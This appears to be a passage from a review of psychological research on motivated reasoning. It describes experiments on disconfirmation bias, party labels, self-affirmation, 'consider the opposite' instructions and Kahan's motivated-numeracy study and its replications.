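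Students with strong feelings also repeated themselves, despite instructions to list distinct thoughts. In the first experiment, a student objecting to a ban on adoption by gay couples wrote that such couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they can provide as much monitoring and money. Edwards and Smith counted these as two versions of one objection. In the second experiment, repetition was most common among students with strong feelings who were reading an uncongenial argument. These students may have run out of distinct objections but still wanted to object, or they may have been too worked up to notice the repetition.

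Repetition is a problem when researchers measure elaboration by counting thoughts, because five listed objections may all describe the same flaw. It could also mislead the person making the list. Edwards and Smith suspect that people treat a long list of objections as a sign that they have refuted the argument.

The second experiment used paper booklets and did not record reading times. In their discussion, Edwards and Smith nevertheless refer to larger differences in reading time among emotional participants in this experiment, but it produced no data that could support that remark.

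### When it pays to look for a flaw

Edwards and Smith argue that searching selectively for flaws can be rational. Looking for a flaw takes effort, so it is worth doing only when a flaw is fairly likely. Suppose a reader gains five points for finding a flaw and loses one point for each search. Searching is then worthwhile if the chance of finding a flaw is above one in five. A reader who expects to find a flaw in 40% of uncongenial arguments and 10% of congenial ones should check only the uncongenial ones. Scientists do something similar when they recheck their equipment after a surprising result but not after an expected one.

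Edwards and Smith do not think this excuses everything their participants did. People may have formed the original beliefs carelessly, and repeating an objection does not make it stronger. Someone who checks only the other side's arguments will also find flaws only there. If they take that imbalance as new evidence that their own side is right, they use their belief twice, the mistake that polarised the two readers in the Bayesian example.

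The instructions cause a further difficulty. Edwards and Smith asked people to judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premise, but in step 3 of the model, people search for evidence against the conclusion as well as for problems with the premises. Evidence against the conclusion is irrelevant to whether it follows. This may explain why Wolfe and Kurby's students were no better at recognising bad one-sentence arguments when they disagreed with them, since objections to the conclusion would lower the ratings of good and bad arguments alike.

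### Arguments from real campaigns

Single-premise arguments about a social issue are tamer than those in political campaigns, and Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, argue that they may not provoke the feelings that drive biased reasoning. In their theory, political ideas evoke likes and dislikes even before a person is aware of what the idea is, and these feelings direct later thinking. They took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from political parties and interest groups such as the National Rifle Association, and edited them to be similar in length and complexity.

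Taber and Lodge ran two studies at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students. Each student rated four arguments for and four against a policy on one of two issues, and chose what to read about the other. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and be even-handed, and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. A quiz of 17 factual questions about politics measured their political sophistication.

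Students generally gave higher ratings to arguments that agreed with their own opinion. The table shows how much a student's opinion affected the gap between their ratings of arguments for and against the policy. A value of 0 would mean that opinion made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that moving from complete opposition to complete support shifted the gap from one end of its scale to the other.

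| Issue and study | All students | Least informed third | Most informed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first study | 0.42 | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Gun control, first study | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second study | 0.38 | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| Gun control, second study | 0.33 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.48 |

The most informed third of the students showed the bias every time, while the least informed third showed it clearly only once. The figures for each third are rough because they come from about 20 people.

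#### Time and thoughts

The computer timed students from when they opened an argument until they submitted a rating. On average, they took one or two seconds longer over uncongenial arguments, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The gap was four to seven seconds, or 25–50%, among politically informed students and those with strong attitudes. Students who knew little and had weak attitudes spent longer on congenial arguments. These studies support the disconfirmation model's prediction about time mainly for people who know and care about politics.

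In the second study, students also listed their thoughts about two arguments on each side, averaging 2.5 thoughts per argument. They wrote more about arguments against their own position, and nearly all of those thoughts were critical. This was a better test than Edwards and Smith's in one respect, because students responded to arguments rather than bare conclusions. The most informed students wrote the most and showed the largest difference between the two sides.

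Some of these thoughts were not elaboration, because students wrote only that they liked or disliked an argument, even though Taber and Lodge had asked them to leave their feelings out and focus on what made it weak or strong. Other students added facts of their own or commented on the source or the evidence.

#### Choosing what to read

To study selective exposure, Taber and Lodge showed each student a board with sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the group it came from. Students knew where each group stood and could open eight arguments. The most informed students chose 70–75% of theirs from groups on their own side. For example, the most informed opponents of stricter gun control opened on average six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Students spent about two seconds longer on arguments against their view than on arguments for it, and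 the most informed spent more than five seconds longer.

The students may have chosen partly on trust, since people expect to learn more from groups they consider reliable. But their task was to prepare to explain both sides, and two arguments from the other side are poor preparation for that.

#### Did attitudes polarise?

Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task with six questions rather than one, and compared the two scores. They found polarisation among the students who had the strongest attitudes, knew the most about politics or showed the most bias in the tasks.

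Their fitted equation predicts that, among the most informed students who rated arguments about affirmative action, one who started at 0.80 on a scale from 0 (completely opposed) to 1 (completely in favour) would move to about 0.87, and one who started at 0.30 would move to about 0.23. Less informed students did not generally polarise, though they did after rating these arguments.

This is better evidence than the self-reported changes in Lord and colleagues' experiment, and the theory predicts the link with biased processing. But Taber and Lodge, like Lord and colleagues, had no comparison group that read no arguments, so thinking about the issue could alone have caused the polarisation. Some of the gun control results are significant only at the lenient 10% level. In later experiments, Velez and Liu found no polarisation from civil arguments.

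#### Why knowledge might increase bias

Taber and Lodge explain the role of sophistication by saying that informed people have more knowledge to use against unwelcome arguments. Someone who knows the gun control debate, for example, can quickly think of a statistic that counters an argument they dislike. They think less informed people lack the motivation and the means to defend a position. This would make their ratings more balanced without making their judgement more careful, so Taber and Lodge do not conclude that less informed people are fairer.

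The result is a correlation, because researchers can't assign people to follow politics for a lifetime. Informed students may also differ from others in how much they care about their side or how consistent their opinions are. Later experiments tested whether numeracy, a more specific skill, has the same effect.

### Bias in quick judgements

If people rate arguments that conflict with their beliefs as weaker because they deliberately search for reasons to reject them, the bias should take some time to develop. In the mouse-tracking experiment reported in *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024), 249 British residents judged 48 very short arguments as strong or weak, usually within about five seconds each. The computer also recorded the path of the mouse, which tends to bend when people hesitate between two answers.

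Participants' opinions had a large effect on their accuracy. They judged 81% of arguments correctly when their opinion favoured the right answer, as with a strong argument for their side or a weak one against it. When their opinion favoured the wrong answer, they got 47% right, and they recognised only 36% of strong arguments against their side as strong. Yet they took almost exactly the same time in both cases, and their mouse paths showed no meaningful difference in hesitation.

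The equal times do not contradict Edwards and Smith. Each of the two situations mixes congenial and uncongenial arguments, so any extra time spent on uncongenial ones would cancel out. The size of the bias in such quick answers is a problem for the disconfirmation model, because a few seconds leave little time for a long search of memory. People may sometimes rate an argument as weak simply because they disagree with its claim. Every argument stated its claim before its reason, so some participants could have answered without reading the reason. They would then have failed to elaborate, rather than elaborated in a biased way, although both produce the same rating.

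### Whether memory explains the bias

Congenial arguments might also seem strong because they activate related knowledge, which readers then use as extra evidence. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this in the 2025 study *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. If so, readers should be more likely to recognise congenial statements they had read than uncongenial ones, and also more likely to falsely recognise congenial statements they had not read.

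The 112 participants rated eight arguments, half good and half inconsistent, and then took a surprise memory test. For each argument, they saw ten statements and rated how sure they were that they had read each one, from 1 (definitely new) to 6 (definitely old).

Beliefs affected the ratings of arguments much as before. Ratings differed by 1.2 points on the six-point quality scale between the two ends of the belief scale, compared with 0.68 points between good and inconsistent arguments. The memory test also worked, since people rated old statements 1.45 points higher than new ones. Congenial statements did not seem more familiar overall. They seemed more familiar only for inconsistent arguments, by about a quarter of a point from one end of the belief scale to the other.

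This counts against memory as the general explanation, because beliefs affected ratings of good arguments about as much as ratings of inconsistent ones. Deans-Browne and colleagues suggest that people fall back on their beliefs when a memory task is difficult. Participants found it harder to tell old statements from new ones for the inconsistent arguments, which contained points on both sides.

However, the memory test could have missed some of what readers added. Someone might think of three supporting facts while reading, give a higher rating because of them, and still remember later that none of them was in the text. That person would do well on the test. Having readers list their thoughts as they read would be a more direct way to look for such additions.

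### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Congenial and uncongenial arguments usually differ in content, so one may be better than the other. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, removed this difference by having people judge their own words. In two experiments, participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One of these was actually their own. Many of the participants who did not notice this rejected their own argument.

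The finding suggests that people check an argument less strictly while producing it than when it seems to come from someone else. It shows that readers can accept or reject the same text depending on whose argument they think it is. This is not quite disconfirmation bias, because the problems did not involve long-held beliefs.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that makes distrust of strangers a less likely explanation. Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber argue that trust should influence how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not their verdict once they have made that effort.

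A bigger worry is that the main result leaves out everyone who noticed the trick, which was about half the participants according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the experiments. Those who noticed tended to do better on the logic problems. Some of the rest may have paid little attention when they wrote their arguments or when they judged them. Others may have noticed and kept quiet, a possibility that *Restoring sight in choice blindness* raises about experiments of this kind.

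### Do the objections cause the rating?

When people rate an argument 2 out of 7 and then list four objections, the objections may have led to the rating. Or people may have given the low rating because they disliked the conclusion, and thought of the objections only when asked for them. According to the disconfirmation model, the objections come first, but the lists would look the same either way.

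People can give reasons that played no part in their decision. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the pictures, and people then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. In other experiments, reported in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people defended opinions opposite to those they had given a few minutes earlier.

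People also do not always take a request for reasons as a question about causes. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes an imaginary shopper, Swati, who is asked why she chose a pair of stockings. She takes this as a request to justify the choice and does not try to work out what led her to it. A participant who has just rated an argument as weak may likewise use a thought-listing page to justify the rating, without trying to work out what led to it.

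Reading times avoid this problem because the reading happens before the rating, so they are useful alongside thought lists. But a long reading time followed by a list of objections does not show that the reader was thinking of those objections during the extra seconds.

Asking people directly whether they counterargued is no more reliable. Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, gave 528 Americans an argument against their own view of quotas for women candidates. People who said they had counterargued more changed their opinions less. But they reported this after reading, and people whose opinions haven't changed may infer that they argued back. Valli and Nai also warn that people may not recall their thinking accurately.

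Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfere with people's thoughts. *The Role of Bolstering and Counterarguing Mindsets in Persuasion* cites a 1964 study by Festinger and Maccoby in which distracting people who opposed a message made it more persuasive, apparently because they could not counterargue. If people only made up objections afterwards to justify their judgement, preventing those objections should not have changed anyone's mind. But distraction affects more than counterarguing, and a change in attitude is not the same as a rating of argument quality.

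Researchers can also ask for different numbers of objections. In *When less is more and more is less*, Walter and Cohen did this in two experiments, with 392 and 210 people who had read a personal account in favour of physician-assisted suicide. Producing many counterarguments could make people resist the message, but finding it hard to produce them could make the message seem convincing. Among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, asking for seven counterarguments increased resistance. Listing thoughts, even at a researcher's request, can therefore change the attitudes it is meant to help explain, so an experimenter who wants to measure both has to choose their order carefully. Taber and Lodge had half their students list thoughts before the final attitude questions and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference to polarisation.

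## Experiments that assign the preference, the expectation or the instructions

The students who wrote long lists of objections to arguments they disagreed with had formed their views before the experiment. People who disagree about the death penalty usually know different things about it, as well as wanting different things to be true. Prior beliefs alone might therefore explain the results, and Kunda describes this possibility as the most damaging objection to research on motivated reasoning.

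Random assignment answers part of this objection. If an experimenter randomly assigns people a preference, an expectation or an instruction, the groups will have similar knowledge on average, so a difference in their judgements should come from what the experimenter assigned. Qiao did this with payments, and Little and Nunnari did it by assigning sides. But an experimenter may assign more than intended. For example, a worrying medical result is surprising as well as unwelcome, and a party's endorsement of a policy also gives people information about the policy.

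An expectation alone can bias careful readers, mainly when the arguments are ambiguous. People also check unwelcome results more than welcome ones, although surprise explains some of the difference. Asking people to be fair seems to do little, but asking them to imagine the opposite result can help.

### Waiting for a test strip to change colour

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a preference by making them worry about their health. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of the procedure. The experimenters said they were testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person wetted a strip of paper with saliva and watched for it to change colour. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant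 they did not. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed colour.

Everyone looked at the same blank strip, and only its meaning differed. People hoping for green waited much longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence from damning information on cards that they turned over one at a time. They could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few.

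Ditto and Lopez concluded that people need less evidence to accept a conclusion they want than one they don't. In their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe Ditto's as a "quantity of processing" view, in which people accept good news quickly and think harder about bad news. They trace to Kunda a contrasting "quality of processing" view, in which people choose different rules and comparisons depending on what they want to believe. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people could do both.

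Ditto's view implies that people will accept bad news if the evidence for it is good enough. Ditto and four colleagues tested this in 1998 by also varying how reliable the enzyme test seemed. According to Renner's summary in *Biased Reasoning*, people who got good news believed it equally whether the test seemed reliable or unreliable. People who got bad news believed it much more when the test seemed reliable, and then about as much as people who got good news did. Selective scrutiny predicts this pattern, which Wolfe and Kurby did not find with one-sentence arguments.

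However, most people expect to be healthy, so the bad news was probably also less expected than the good news. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that they have the deficiency. The table shows how likely a result is to be right if the test is wrong 10% or 30% of the time.

| | Test wrong 10% of the time | Test wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | 99% | 98% |
| **Bad result** | 32% | 11% |

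The test's reliability matters much more to someone with a bad result than to someone with a good one. A bad result from either test is also more likely to be wrong than right, so it makes sense to wait a little longer or try again. A person who expected to be healthy but had no preference about the result would do the same.

### Bad news that people expected

Renner separated wishes from expectations by studying a real cholesterol test, for which many people expected bad news. Visitors to a health screening in Berlin said what level they expected, had a blood test and learned their actual level. They then rated how likely the result was to be wrong or to reflect a temporary fluctuation. Renner analysed the answers of the 590 people who came back for a second test six months later.

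At the first screening, 413 participants learned that their cholesterol was too high. Of these, 285 had expected the result and 128 had not. The bad news made people doubt the test only if they had not expected it. If people doubted bad news just because it was unwelcome, the 285 who had expected it should have doubted the test too.

At the second screening, people doubted bad news only when it contradicted their first result. They also doubted unexpected good news that contradicted their first result. They accepted good news they had expected, whether or not it agreed with the earlier test. Renner takes this to mean that people think carefully about news that is bad or unexpected, and check other news very little.

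Even the uncritical acceptance of expected good news may have been reasonable. Someone who changed their diet after a bad first result had reason to expect a better second one and to believe it. Renner also measured expectations rather than assigning them, so people who expected high cholesterol may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about their health. Only 111 people had results that changed from good to bad or the reverse, which makes the comparisons at the second screening less certain. Still, the study gives a reason not to interpret all doubt about bad news as wishful thinking.

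### An expectation about an answering machine

In Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment with the invented answering machine, participants had no obvious reason to want the machine to be good or bad. Their expectations came from the source they were randomly assigned, either *Consumer Reports* or the shop's pamphlet. The experiment, reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), also independently varied whether participants thought their opinion was important and whether the arguments were clearly strong, clearly weak or mixed.

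| | Clearly strong or clearly weak arguments | Mixed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Opinion seemed unimportant** | Participants went by the source | Participants went by the source |
| **Opinion seemed important** | Participants went mainly by the arguments | Participants went by both, and the source affected what they thought of the arguments |

Participants who thought their opinion was unimportant relied on the source even when the arguments plainly contradicted it. Among the other participants, a source that agreed with clearly strong or clearly weak arguments could add to the arguments' effect, but did not change how people thought about the arguments.

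The source biased elaboration only when the task was important and the arguments were mixed. As a made-up example, suppose the description had said that the machine has only three buttons. A reader who expects a good product may think it will be easy to use, while one who expects a bad product may think it can't do much. A machine that loses messages is harder to interpret charitably.

This is an ability bias in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, since it doesn't require people to want a particular conclusion. It may not be an error, because *Consumer Reports* tests products and a sensible shopper would give its opinion some weight. But the source affected attitudes both directly and through people's thoughts about the arguments. If participants used the source to interpret the three buttons favourably, and then counted the buttons and the source as two separate reasons to like the machine, they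 used the same information twice.

Chaiken and Maheswaran assigned people a source but did not assign their thoughts, so people may have decided they liked the machine and then listed thoughts to match.

An assigned expectation can also affect how much people think. In a 1991 experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken, people with an important task thought carefully whether or not the message fitted the cue they had received, while people with an unimportant task did so only when the message clashed with the cue. Edwards and Smith's students spent longer on arguments that conflicted with beliefs they already held, but in the 1991 experiment a conflict with an expectation set by the cue was enough to prompt more careful thought.

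### Party labels on a welfare policy

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a reason to agree or disagree with a policy by telling them which party supported it. His *Party Over Policy* describes four experiments from 2003, and Ditto and colleagues included one of them in their review of partisan bias.

In the first experiment, Cohen recruited students with strong political views and told them that the study was about memory for news. They read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In one version, the proposal offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps and two years of college tuition, among other benefits. In the other, it offered $250 a month and partial medical insurance for at most 18 months. Both proposals were more extreme than any real programme. The report also said either that 95% of Democrats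 and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the proposal, or the reverse.

On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the policy 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if they did not. Conservatives rated it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if they did not. With party labels, liberals did not prefer the generous version any more than conservatives did. But when Cohen tested the two versions without labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one, so students could tell them apart.

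Nearly all of the 72 students whose answers Cohen analysed remembered both the policy and the endorsements accurately, so they had not ignored the details. They also rated a policy higher when it seemed out of character for the party supporting it. With Republican support, the generous version scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic support, the harsh version scored 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though the second difference could be due to chance. Students may have put more trust in politicians who went against their usual bias, which would be sensible. Cohen also suggests that people may prefer moderates, or may think more carefully about messages that surprise them.

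Students did not think they had followed their party. When asked what had contributed to their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and their own philosophy of government 5.88, but the views of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. Cohen's participants did expect party positions to sway other people, particularly their political opponents.

Cohen argues that an endorsement changes what people believe they are judging. He cites a 1948 study by Solomon Asch in which students told that their peers disliked "politicians" thought of corrupt officials, while those told that their peers admired them thought of statesmen such as Franklin Roosevelt. A Republican who learns that the party backs a job training scheme may likewise think of it as teaching useful skills rather than giving money away. In Cohen's fourth experiment, endorsements changed the facts people assumed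 about the policy and the moral values they associated with it, which supported this account.

The results are harder to interpret because the endorsements came with arguments, so students who saw different endorsements also read different arguments. When Democrats supported the policy, for instance, the report quoted one who said it would ease the burden on the poor and a Republican who said it cost too much. When Republicans supported it, a Democrat dismissed it as "only a band-aid effort". Voters may also reasonably trust their own party's judgement, as Tappin and colleagues argue about all experiments of this kind. Cohen's results are good evidence that a party label can outweigh the content of a policy among committed partisans who have read it, and that they don't notice the label's influence. They are weaker evidence that people follow the label because they want to agree with their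 party.

### Making a belief less important to the self

To show that a motive matters, an experimenter would ideally change it without telling people anything about the issue. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tried to do this with self-affirmation, reminding people of something they value about themselves. They theorised that people defend some beliefs because their self-worth partly depends on them. A supporter of capital punishment who has just been thinking about being a good friend has another source of self-worth, so evidence against the death penalty should be less threatening.

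In their first experiment, 47 supporters and 25 opponents of capital punishment began with what they thought was a memory exercise. Half wrote about times when a quality they valued, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. All then read a four-page scientific report that opposed their view of capital punishment. The reports given to supporters and opponents described the same research methods but opposite results.

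Students who had written about a valued quality found the report more persuasive than those who had listed their meals, and a second experiment gave the same result. A quality such as a sense of humour is not evidence about whether executions deter murder, so a difference in prior beliefs cannot explain the result. Earlier research on self-esteem had suggested that people who feel better about themselves are harder to persuade.

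A third experiment counts against the alternative explanation that self-affirmation puts people in a good mood and makes them agreeable. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights judged a debate between an advocate from each side. Those who had affirmed themselves were more critical of the advocate they agreed with and less confident in their own opinions.

However, all the reports on capital punishment were persuasive. Without a weak report for comparison, we cannot tell whether self-affirmation helped students to recognise good evidence (improved discrimination, in signal detection terms) or made them readier to accept any evidence against their view (a shifted threshold). Self-affirmation would make readers more objective only if it improved discrimination.

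#### People whose politics are central to who they are

If people defend beliefs to protect their sense of self, bias should be strongest among those whose self-esteem depends most on their political identity, a dependence psychologists call ego-involvement. Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with arguments for a tax on meat to slow climate change. They expected people to be more persuaded by a source who shared their politics, and ego-involvement to strengthen this effect.

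In the first study, 651 Americans answered questions about their politics and a tax. About two weeks later, Carpenter and Cruz gave them all the same message, but randomly assigned whether it came from a conservative, liberal or neutral organisation. Participants then said how likely they were to try to persuade others to support the tax. Overall, people responded no better to a source on their own side. Contrary to expectation, the source mattered more to people with lower ego-involvement, meaning those whose politics were less important to them. Whichever source they read, highly involved Republicans hardly changed and highly involved Democrats became the keenest to promote the tax.

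The second study, with 855 people, measured attitudes to the tax and used a conservative radio host, a liberal professor and the head of an agricultural company as speakers. Democrats responded better than Republicans to the professor, but Republicans did not respond better than Democrats to the radio host. Ego-involvement had no significant influence on how much the source changed attitudes to the tax, but it had some influence for vegetarianism and animal testing, which the message was not about. The professor's politics mattered more to highly involved people for vegetarianism, as Carpenter and Cruz had predicted, but less for animal testing.

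Carpenter and Cruz call ego-involvement an "inconsistent moderator", and the effects they did find were small. One reason may be that highly involved people had already settled their opinions. Another may be that the speakers in the second study used slightly different language, so participants may have been responding to the wording as well as the politics.

People who felt more "oneness" (a sense of shared identity) with the source changed their attitudes to the tax more, with a correlation of 0.36 in the second study. But participants reported this feeling after reading the message, so it may have caused the change in attitude or resulted from it.

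### Which wishes matter, and when

The mixed results on ego-involvement are part of a larger uncertainty about what motivated reasoning requires, which Hutmacher and colleagues list among the field's main open questions. Kunda proposed that any wish about a conclusion could bias reasoning, while others argue that the wish has to involve a person's sense of self. It is hard to choose between these views because many wishes can be described either way. A coffee drinker who rejects a study on the harms of coffee may simply enjoy coffee, or may see drinking it as part of who they are.

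Some evidence favours the broader view. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies that found similar biases in simple learning tasks with no connection to the self. In Qiao's experiment, 13 cents was enough to bias some people's guesses about an urn. But psychologists do not yet know whether the bias in these tasks comes from the same mental process as the bias in political reasoning.

Even if identity is what matters, researchers have to decide whether to measure a specific attitude, such as opposition to a carbon tax, or the broader commitment it may depend on, such as conservatism. The broader commitment could explain why the same person resists evidence on several unrelated issues. But it is a poor guide to individuals' attitudes, because some conservatives strongly support climate policies. The connection between commitment and attitude also varies between countries. Gun control, for example,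 divides the American parties but is not a partisan issue in many other places.

Hutmacher and colleagues are more confident about what limits the bias. It appears to be strongest when information is ambiguous, which fits Chaiken and Maheswaran's result. It is also limited because people have to live with the consequences of their beliefs. Believing that you are a talented athlete may help you train, but if the belief is false, you will not hold it for many races. People may also give up a preferred view once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming.

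Celniker and Ditto partly separated wishes from expectations by asking people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, before showing them a study of the policy. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, both answers helped to explain the bias in people's ratings of the study's methods. This suggests that neither a purely motivational nor a purely Bayesian account is enough. But Celniker and Ditto measured these wishes and beliefs rather than assigning them, and someone may believe that a policy works because they want it to, or want the policy because they believe it works.

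### "Be unbiased" and "consider the opposite"

Experimenters can also tell participants how to read the evidence. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with two new sets of instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing the evidence, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

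Students told to be unbiased favoured the study on their own side about as much as students given no special instructions. Students who considered the opposite did not show this bias. The researchers found a similar difference in a second experiment, on how people choose questions to learn about someone's personality.

A plea for fairness may fail even with willing people, because they already believe they are being fair and see nothing to correct. Cohen's students, for example, sincerely believed that their views were based on the details of the welfare policy. Considering the opposite gives people something specific to do, and may expose an inconsistency they had missed. A supporter of capital punishment who has dismissed a study because it covered only ten pairs of states has to ask whether ten pairs would have seemed too few if the result had supported their view.

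Later experiments also suggest that general instructions are not enough to remove the bias. Taber and Lodge told everyone to be even-handed, and Edwards and Smith told everyone to ignore whether the conclusion was true, but they still found a strong prior belief effect. Neither study had a comparison group without the instruction, so the instruction may still have reduced the bias. Velez and Liu did assign the instruction at random, but its effect on people's certainty differed between their first two experiments.

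Hutmacher and colleagues cite other experiments in which paying people for accuracy, reminding them to be accurate or giving them feedback on their own bias reduced motivated reasoning to some degree. With payment, though, it can be hard to tell whether people reasoned differently or just stopped giving the answer that suits their side.

Considering the opposite can overcorrect if some of the original bias was reasonable. The supporter in the Bayesian example had good grounds for trusting the study that contradicted their view less. If they considered the opposite and rated both studies equally, they would be ignoring relevant information about which was more likely to contain a mistake.

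But the instruction could still help that reader reach the right conclusion about the claim itself. The calculation should use the study's reliability as it seemed before the reader took the result into account. A reader who first marks the study down because its result conflicts with their belief, and then weighs the result against that belief, counts the belief twice. Judging the methods as if the result had gone the other way helps prevent this mistake.

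## Whether ability, knowledge and expertise reduce the bias

Telling people to be fair may do little because they lack the skill to act on the advice. If so, people who reason well or know a lot about the subject should be less biased. Ability could instead make the bias worse, because an able reader can find better objections to an unwelcome argument.

Ability, knowledge and expertise do not reliably reduce the bias. More able people usually get more answers right, and in most studies this is true even when they dislike the right answer, but they tend to favour their own side about as much as everyone else. Knowledge of a subject can make people more objective or more biased. Scientists also rate research more highly when they agree with its findings.

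### A table about skin cream and guns

In the best-known test of the two predictions, people had to work out what a small table of numbers showed. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) calls the first prediction the "science comprehension thesis". On this view, Americans disagree about risks such as climate change because many cannot understand the evidence, so those who can should disagree less.

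The "identity-protective cognition thesis" holds that people often have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a person whose friends reject that opinion could lose their trust or even lose work. Able people have the same incentive to agree with their group and are better equipped to act on it, so the thesis predicts that the most able members of opposing groups will disagree the most.

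The researchers used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In 2013 they gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four versions of a further problem. One version described a trial of a new skin cream. Participants saw the counts below but not the percentages.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Proportion that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
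| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. Many more people used the cream than went without it, so the fair comparison is between the proportions who got better, and that proportion was larger without the cream. A hurried reader sees that 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, and wrongly concludes that the cream works. Another common shortcut, comparing the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did, leads to the same mistake.

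For the gun control versions, Kahan and colleagues kept the numbers and changed the labels. The rows now separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime fell or rose. With those labels, the table shows that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban. Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer, so the researchers could make it suit liberals or conservatives without changing the arithmetic.

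Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants answered incorrectly, which is worse than guessing. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream versions, but only the most numerate tenth did well, with 75% answering correctly. On the gun control versions, only 57% of that group answered correctly.

The next table shows how much numeracy helped people read the gun data. It gives the estimated difference in the chance of a correct answer between someone who solved seven of the nine word problems and someone who solved three.

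| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer did not suit their politics |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberal Democrats** | 32 points | 11 points (not significant) |
| **Conservative Republicans** | 21 points | 3 points (not significant) |

Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer fitted their politics, so the more numerate participants were more divided. Among people who had solved seven numeracy problems, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, compared with 25 points among people who had solved three. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream.

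Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people stop thinking when the shortcut gives an answer they like, whatever their numeracy. If they dislike the answer, they look again, but only the numerate are likely to work out the proportions. The researchers also rule out that people simply chose their party's answer without reading the table. If they had, less numerate people would have done as well as anyone when their party's answer was correct, but they did much worse.

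This is much like the disconfirmation model that Edwards and Smith proposed for arguments, in which people search for flaws only when they disagree. But the table has one correct answer, so a second look can only help, whereas people who look again at an argument can always find another objection, good or bad.

Differing expectations could explain these results without any wish to agree with a group. Liberals and conservatives expect different things of gun control as well as wanting different things, and more numerate people might rely more on their expectations. Expectations do seem to have affected the answers, because participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data showed that a ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail.

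People's expectations would not excuse their errors, because they were asked what the invented study had found. Similarly, in the syllogisms, whether the conclusion is true has no bearing on whether it follows from the premises. However, as Edwards and Smith argued, it can be sensible to check a surprising answer more carefully than an expected one.

### The replications

Several researchers tried and failed to reproduce the result. Kahan and Peters replied that many of these attempts used small convenience samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. To address this criticism, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study. They checked beforehand that one of the original researchers considered the panel suitable.

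Each participant gave their position on one of five issues (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes), took a nine-question numeracy test and then interpreted a table about that issue. The tables contained the same numbers Kahan's team had used.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so they were biased. But a given increase in numeracy raised their chance of a correct answer by about the same amount whether the answer suited them (11.1 points) or not (11.0 points). On gun control, the original topic, people with below-average numeracy even appeared more biased than the rest. They were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance.

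Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether prior beliefs could explain the remaining bias. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly if the answer matched what they already believed about the policy's effects. After allowing for this, they were still 8 points more likely to answer correctly if the answer suited their political identity. This is some evidence that identity matters apart from belief, but a single survey question may not capture everything a person believes about gun control.

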